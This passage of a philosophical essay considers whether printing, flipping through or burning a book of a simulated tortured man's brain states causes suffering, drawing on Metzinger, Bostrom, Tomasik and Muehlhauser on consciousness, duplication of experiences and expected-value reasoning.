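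If the view is true, nobody can create an experience or prevent one. The computer that first simulated John Smith's torture caused no suffering that wasn't already in the mathematics. Moravec accepts this, and says that someone who builds a simulation full of people in pain isn't necessarily more wicked than a novelist with unhappy characters, because the suffering exists beforehand and authors "merely look on". A commenter on *Time, Panpsychism, and Substrate Independence* hopes that running a simulation still matters because it increases the number of worlds that contain the experience. But on Marchal's view, arithmetic fixes the weights too, so nobody can change them.

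At the end of Aguirre's story, the djinn accidentally imagines an extremely happy version of the man and fears that it has created an enormous amount of joy. If abstract existence is enough for experience, it needn't worry, because the happy man and the man in agony both existed before the djinn wanted revenge.

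## Whether flipping the book would be wrong

Even if flipping through John Smith's book produced some kind of experience, it might not be suffering, as pain asymbolia shows. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, proposes four conditions and holds that a system can't suffer if it fails any of them:

1. *Consciousness*: the system has experiences.
2. *A self-model*: it consciously represents itself, so it experiences the pain as its own.
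3. *Negative valence*: the self-model includes a state that the system wants to end.
4. *Transparency*: the system can't experience that state as a representation. The pain simply seems real, and the system can't step back from it.

He doesn't claim that a system that meets all four must suffer.

John Smith's pages describe everything on this list. The 120 trillion numbers for each state include those that record his sense of his own body, his alarm and his wish for the pain to stop. But the pages can describe a self-model without having one. Metzinger thinks of the self-model as an instrument an organism uses to control itself and to monitor whether it is intact. In the run, the simulated self-model does this job, because when it registers an injury, the simulated arm pulls away. On paper, the same numbers control nothing, just as a drawing of a thermostat doesn't control the heating.

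Negative valence raises a similar difficulty. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik explains that a few firing neurons have no specific meaning on their own. Whether they mean "I like this" or "bananas are yellow" depends on the rest of the brain, including what it does next. A reader of the book can work out from later pages that a signal was an alarm, but the printed signal doesn't trigger a response.

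Metzinger counts only conscious states as transparent, so a page can't meet the transparency condition unless it is already conscious. A page can't recognise that it is only a representation, but that isn't enough, since the same is true of a road map.

None of this will persuade someone who thinks that the right states are enough for experience. She will say that each page contains a complete state of a man who is conscious, has a self-model and wants his pain to end. She can still use the conditions to judge which books might cause suffering. A book that recorded only his visual cortex would presumably contain no self-model, so she could flip through it without making anyone suffer, even if doing so produced an experience of green.

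Metzinger advises people to "err on the side of caution" and give moral consideration to any system that can activate a conscious self-model, however rudimentary. A computer that simulates a whole brain might be such a system, but a book can't activate anything, so the advice applies mainly to people considering running the simulation.

### When the harm happens

Somebody ran the simulation, printed the states, kept the book on a shelf and later flipped through it. Which of these acts did harm depends on when the suffering happens, if it happens at all. The table compares four hypotheses.

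| Hypothesis | Making the book | Flipping through it | Burning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the run causes suffering | The run does harm, and the printing adds none | Adds nothing | Prevents nothing |
| Each flip causes suffering | The run does harm, and the printing makes more harm possible | Does harm every time | Prevents harm from later flips |
| The book's existence causes suffering | The run does harm, and the printing starts more | Adds nothing | Ends the harm, if the harm lasts as long as the book |
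| The experience exists regardless | Adds nothing | Adds nothing | Prevents nothing |

Flipping through the book is harmful only if each flip causes suffering. If the book's existence causes the suffering, a person who flips through it in a shop does nothing wrong, and the owner who keeps it as a souvenir is much more to blame.

Some people think the book's existence is enough. In *questions about simulating consciousness*, a LessWrong exchange about a stack of pages, one commenter says the stack produces experiences, and that the people in it could feel time pass if suitable laws described its contents. In *Eternalism and its ethical implications*, on the site Reducing Suffering, Tomasik wonders whether a very detailed flip-book might have some moral importance, because the rules that best describe its successive pages are like those that describe successive moments of real physics.

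However, he doubts that flat pictures could capture what happens in a brain, because a film of an actor pretending to suffer could be identical to one of a person in real agony. He thinks it would take three-dimensional replicas of the brain at each moment. This objection doesn't apply to John Smith's book, which lists the state of every synapse instead of showing his face. The book is still open to the objection that pages can fit a rule without anything applying it, as two pages of the altered three-bit book did.

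Tomasik also imagines a future civilisation that keeps frequent backups of simulated brains, including those of digital lab rats in unpleasant experiments. If it needed the results again, it could consult the stored states or repeat the experiment. He would probably choose storage, but he finds the choice less obvious when a long series of states stays on disk for a long time. Storage is clearly better if only running a simulation causes suffering, but if stored states cause suffering for as long as they exist, repeating a ten-second experiment could be kinder than keeping an archive for a century.

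### One flip or a thousand

If each flip causes suffering, a thousand flips would seem to cause a thousand times as much as one. But every flip goes through the same states, and it isn't obvious that an exact repeat of an experience adds any suffering.

In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. *Duplication* is the view that there are two experiences that feel exactly alike, and *Unification* is the view that there is only one, produced by both brains.

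Suppose that flips do cause suffering, and someone flips through John Smith's book a thousand times. On Duplication, this adds a thousand ten-second episodes, or about two hours and 47 minutes of agony. No episode is worse than the one before, because the man on page one never remembers the previous flips. On Unification, even the first flip adds nothing, because the run has already produced that experience. If the book had come from the faulty printer, and no brain had ever been in those states, the first flip would cause ten seconds of agony and the other 999 would add nothing.

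Bostrom defends Duplication. If Unification were true, someone could copy a brain in terrible pain without adding to the pain in the world, and torturing a person would be less bad if an identical brain somewhere was already in the same state. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as the evidence suggests. Chance processes have some tiny probability of producing any given human brain state, so every such state would almost certainly occur somewhere. If Unification were true, nobody could then cause any pain, because every possible pain would already exist. Your brain might even stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight, if it then entered a series of states that a distant brain had already gone through.

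Unification would also make it hard to learn from evidence. If the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, nearly everyone who measures it gets that answer, but in an infinite universe a few unlucky observers get 3.1. We can trust our own reading because correct readings are much more common, but they wouldn't be if identical experiences counted only once.

Bruno Marchal, replying on a mailing list, called the argument from the infinite universe "wishful thinking". He thinks that all experiences do occur, and that ethics still applies because some histories are rare and others common relative to a person's present situation. He is right that a theory can be morally awkward and still be true. But his answer brings back something like Duplication, since calling a history common means counting how often it occurs. Bostrom suggests that Duplication gets part of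 its meaning from its moral implications. If so, moral judgements are relevant to whether we should accept it.

Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps them piece by piece until each consists of the other's original matter. You never seem to move, yet you end up at the other end of the table, so Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there were two experiences throughout, whatever we say about which person had them.

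A commenter on *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* thought that looking up a brain's states in a huge table resembled Unification, because repeated lookups probably wouldn't cause further experience. But someone who accepts Duplication can agree about the lookups, because if one lookup causes no experience, repeating it won't cause any either.

Most people probably accept Duplication in everyday life. Metzinger asks which moments of your life you would keep if, after death, you had to relive them forever in random order. In a small pilot study, philosophy students received text messages at random times and decided whether they would keep the moment just before each message. They kept slightly less than a third. The choice only makes sense if reliving a moment counts again. But Metzinger stipulates that you live through the replayed moments again, and it is in doubt whether flipping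 the book would make anyone live through anything again.

### Counting experiences in a stack of paper

Anyone who accepts Duplication needs a way to tell one experience from two. Bostrom finds one by imagining a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind. He divides it in three steps:

1. Imagine a plane running lengthwise through the middle of every wire and component. No current crosses it.
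2. Slide a thin insulator into the plane.
3. Pull the two insulated halves apart.

The process ends with two computers and, according to Duplication, two experiences. Imagining a plane between the halves can't have doubled anything, and moving them apart seems irrelevant once they are independent, so inserting the insulator must have made the difference. Before that, current would have flowed around a blockage in the upper half by crossing into the lower half, but the insulator made this impossible.

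Tomasik, in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, reports that many people deny that the insulator could change the amount of consciousness, because the mind wouldn't notice it. He answers that the amount could change, since no law of nature conserves consciousness as one conserves energy. But no current was crossing the plane, so the insulator changes only what would have happened in other circumstances, as does the metal between the gears of Olympia's spare copies. Anyone who can't believe that the metal could end a toothache should find it just as hard to believe that the insulator could start one.

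The test is even less help with the book. Suppose someone splits every sheet into two thinner sheets, each with the same print, and the reader turns them in pairs. It is unclear whether she is now flipping through one book or two. The halves of a sheet couldn't compensate for each other before the split, and neither computes anything after it. Someone who thinks that each flip causes suffering therefore needs another way to count the suffering. Counting sheets would mean that splitting the paper doubles it, and counting readers would mean that a second person looking over the reader's shoulder does too.

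Bostrom also argues that the amount of an experience can be a fraction. His example is a computer whose logic gates are each correct only 99 per cent of the time. It would get a million operations in a row right, and so go through exactly the right states, about once in 10⁴³⁶⁵ attempts. If similar lucky runs happened on worse and worse gates, until the outputs were completely random, the computer would at some point stop running the program, but there is no natural point for the experience to vanish. He suggests that its quantity shrinks gradually, so that a lucky run might contain 0.85 of a mind. The pain would feel exactly the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

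The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* leaves open the similar question of whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are. If they can, and Bostrom is right about what determines the amount of consciousness, the book should have none, because changing one of its pages has no effect on the next, just as changing the input to a completely random gate has no effect on its output.

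### Making an experience easier to find

One reader of the flip-book post suggested that flipping through the book might be bad even if turning pages isn't computing. Suppose that every possible experience exists whether or not anything runs it, but that some have more weight than others. Suppose also that an experience has more weight if a shorter program can specify it by giving the laws of physics and its location in the universe. Flipping through the book sends light from its pages in all directions, which might make John Smith's brain states easier to locate and so increase the weight of his agony.

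One simple version of the idea adds up a contribution from every program that finds the experience:

weight = Σ 2^(−Lᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is the length of program i in bits. If a 500-bit program finds the agony in the original computer, and the book makes a second 500-bit program possible, the weight doubles. If the second program needed only 490 bits, it would contribute 1,024 times as much as the first.

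The argument requires at least five assumptions:

1. Every experience exists without anything running it.
2. The weight of an experience determines how much it matters morally.
3. The weight depends on the length of programs in some privileged language.
4. A program that finds a printed record of an experience has found the experience.
5. An open book is easier to find than a closed one.

The reader admitted that several assumptions would have to be true at once, but thought the remaining probability could still be large enough to affect decisions. If each assumption independently had an even chance of being true, the argument would have about a 3 per cent chance of being sound, and even that seems generous. Someone who thinks that only the run caused suffering will reject the fourth assumption, because finding a record of suffering is different from finding suffering itself.

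The second and third assumptions raise a problem even without the book. They imply that a large enough signpost outside the computer room could make the torture in the original run worse by making the run easier to find, even though the signpost wouldn't change the run itself. The reader accepted consequences of this kind, including the possibility that a mind running on a mechanical computer made from a rare mix of metals matters more than a billion minds on less conspicuous hardware. They found this extremely counterintuitive but didn't take it as a refutation.

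Another proposal measures an agent's experience of an event by the length of the shortest program that computes its state afterwards from its state before (the conditional Kolmogorov complexity). A 2008 mailing-list reply, *Re: A formal measure of subjective experience*, objects that "subjective experience" is too ill-defined for this. The measure would also work poorly for John Smith. In a simulation without input, the transition rule already turns each state into the next, so neither a step of agony nor a step of enjoying lunch could score much more than the length of that rule.

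### A million flips

A simpler argument for caution relies only on probability. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that each flip causes ten seconds of agony, that repeated agony adds up, and that a machine flips through the book a million times. The expected amount of agony is

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 10 seconds = 10,000 seconds,

which is as much as a thousand runs would cause if runs cause suffering. This doesn't mean that a thousand of the flips probably hurt somebody. All the flips are alike, so either every one of them causes suffering or none does. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that the machine has done no harm, and a 0.1 per cent chance that it has caused nearly 116 days of agony.

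The result is alarming because someone who only minimised expected suffering would torture 999 people for ten seconds each if that were the only way to stop the machine. The torture would almost certainly prevent no suffering. A smaller probability doesn't remove the problem, because at one chance in a billion, a trillion flips give the same result.

Some people respond that we should ignore very small probabilities, because otherwise anyone could control our decisions by describing a large enough disaster. Ignoring a chance of one in a trillion may be reasonable, but one in a thousand is high enough that no sensible person would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

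A better response is that the calculation gives us no reason to accept the probability it starts from. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) estimated how likely various animals are to be conscious, to help a charitable funder decide which of them to help. He calls his probabilities "made-up" and says it isn't clear how anyone should act on them. He could at least compare the behaviour and nervous systems of fishes and insects with our own, but a flip-book has neither. If we change the probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the expected agony from a million flips falls from 10,000 seconds to a hundredth of a second, and we have no observations that favour either probability.

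However, people usually lose nothing by not flipping the book. If there is one chance in a thousand that flipping causes suffering, a single flip causes an expected hundredth of a second of agony. That is a weak reason to leave the book alone, but someone with no reason to flip through it may as well leave it alone. This doesn't commit them to torturing people to stop the machine, because a guess that justifies a harmless precaution may not justify a serious harm.

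Leaving the book closed as a precaution has a downside when someone needs to read it. A prosecutor might need it to prove that somebody ran the torture simulation. A researcher who refused to look at it might run the simulation again instead. If a run has a 50% chance of causing suffering and a flip has a 0.1% chance of causing the same amount, the new run causes 500 times as much expected suffering.

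The same reasoning also suggests that the book's existence is a greater concern than flipping it. If there is one chance in a thousand that the book causes continuous agony for as long as it exists, fifty years on a shelf comes to about 18 days of expected agony, compared with less than three hours for a million flips. Someone who takes these figures seriously should therefore destroy the book, since leaving it unflipped would not remove the larger risk.

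### Reasons with no victim in the book

Flipping through the book could be wrong even if it causes no suffering. A reader who believes that each flip hurts John Smith's copy, and flips for that reason, is trying to torture someone. If he is mistaken, he hurts nobody, but he resembles a man who fires a gun into a bed without knowing it is empty. This objection depends on what the reader believes and wants, so it doesn't apply to a printer who flips through the book to check the page numbers.

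Another objection is that enjoying the book could make someone crueller to real people. Immanuel Kant objected to cruelty to animals on similar grounds, although he denied that we owe animals anything directly. Whether the book would have this effect is an empirical question. Many people have drowned a character in the computer game *The Sims* without becoming a danger to real people.

John Smith himself may also object. Someone seized him and scanned his brain, and the book contains his memories and private thoughts as well as the record of the pain. He has good reason to want strangers not to look through it, even if neither the run nor the flipping hurt his copy.

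Buying the book may be worse than flipping through it. Suppose the publisher runs a new torture simulation for every thousand copies it sells. Each purchase then pays for a thousandth of a run on average. If there is an even chance that a run causes suffering, each purchase causes an expected 0.005 seconds of agony. That is half the figure for a single flip, but it depends on a much more plausible view about where the suffering occurs and on ordinary facts about publishing. A reader who finds a discarded copy gives the publisher no money, and demand for new simulations could even fall if people who would have paid for them settled for old books.

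### Whether intuitions about the book are evidence

Some people who are sure that paper can't suffer would still rather not flip through John Smith's book. One commenter on *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* thought nearly all the badness came from the original simulation, but still had a strong aversion to playing back the states, even in encrypted form. The commenter suspected the aversion wouldn't survive further reflection.

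The post's author concluded that moral intuition doesn't work in these cases, and worried slightly that thinking about them too hard would damage it for real cases. Someone replied that the intuitions do work but conflict, so people have to think carefully about trade-offs and borderline cases.

People learn to recognise suffering from faces, voices and bodies, and they make mistakes when those signs are misleading. Tomasik gives the example of a recording of a baby's cry, which sounds awful even though nobody nearby needs help. People can also feel too little concern, for example when an animal is ugly. Tomasik thinks considered judgements should overrule these immediate reactions.

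We can test a reaction by changing something that can't matter and seeing whether the reaction changes too. Muehlhauser's test cases for moral intuition include a short program that only keeps increasing a variable called my_pain. Renaming the variable my_score would probably remove any unease about the program, although the program would still do the same thing. The aversion to John Smith's book may fail this test. If the cover said *Synaptic Data, Volume 3*, few people would hesitate to flip through its columns of figures.

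People's confidence that paper can't suffer is open to question too. It comes from experience with ordinary paper, which has never held a complete description of a brain. The same confidence leads people to think that nobody could suffer when clerks calculate a brain's states by hand, a conclusion that a computationalist has good reason to doubt.

How much these intuitions count also depends on what moral judgements are about. Muehlhauser treats his as judgements about what he would value if he were better informed. Tomasik thinks that "suffering", unlike "mass", has no precise definition, so people have to choose which processes to care about. On views like these, an intuition that survives reflection is evidence about a person's own values, and two people who agree on every fact about the book might still treat it differently. If there is a further fact about whether flipping the book hurts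 anybody, people can't discover it by consulting their values.

It would be a mistake to reject every intuition about cases far from everyday life, because the arguments against suffering in the book rely on some of them. One is that burning a one-time pad in Lima can't stop a pain in Oslo. This intuition is about what can affect an experience, and it doesn't depend on the book's appearance or title. It would be the same if the page were a hard disk, the pad were a magnetic tape and the experience were a pleasant lunch.
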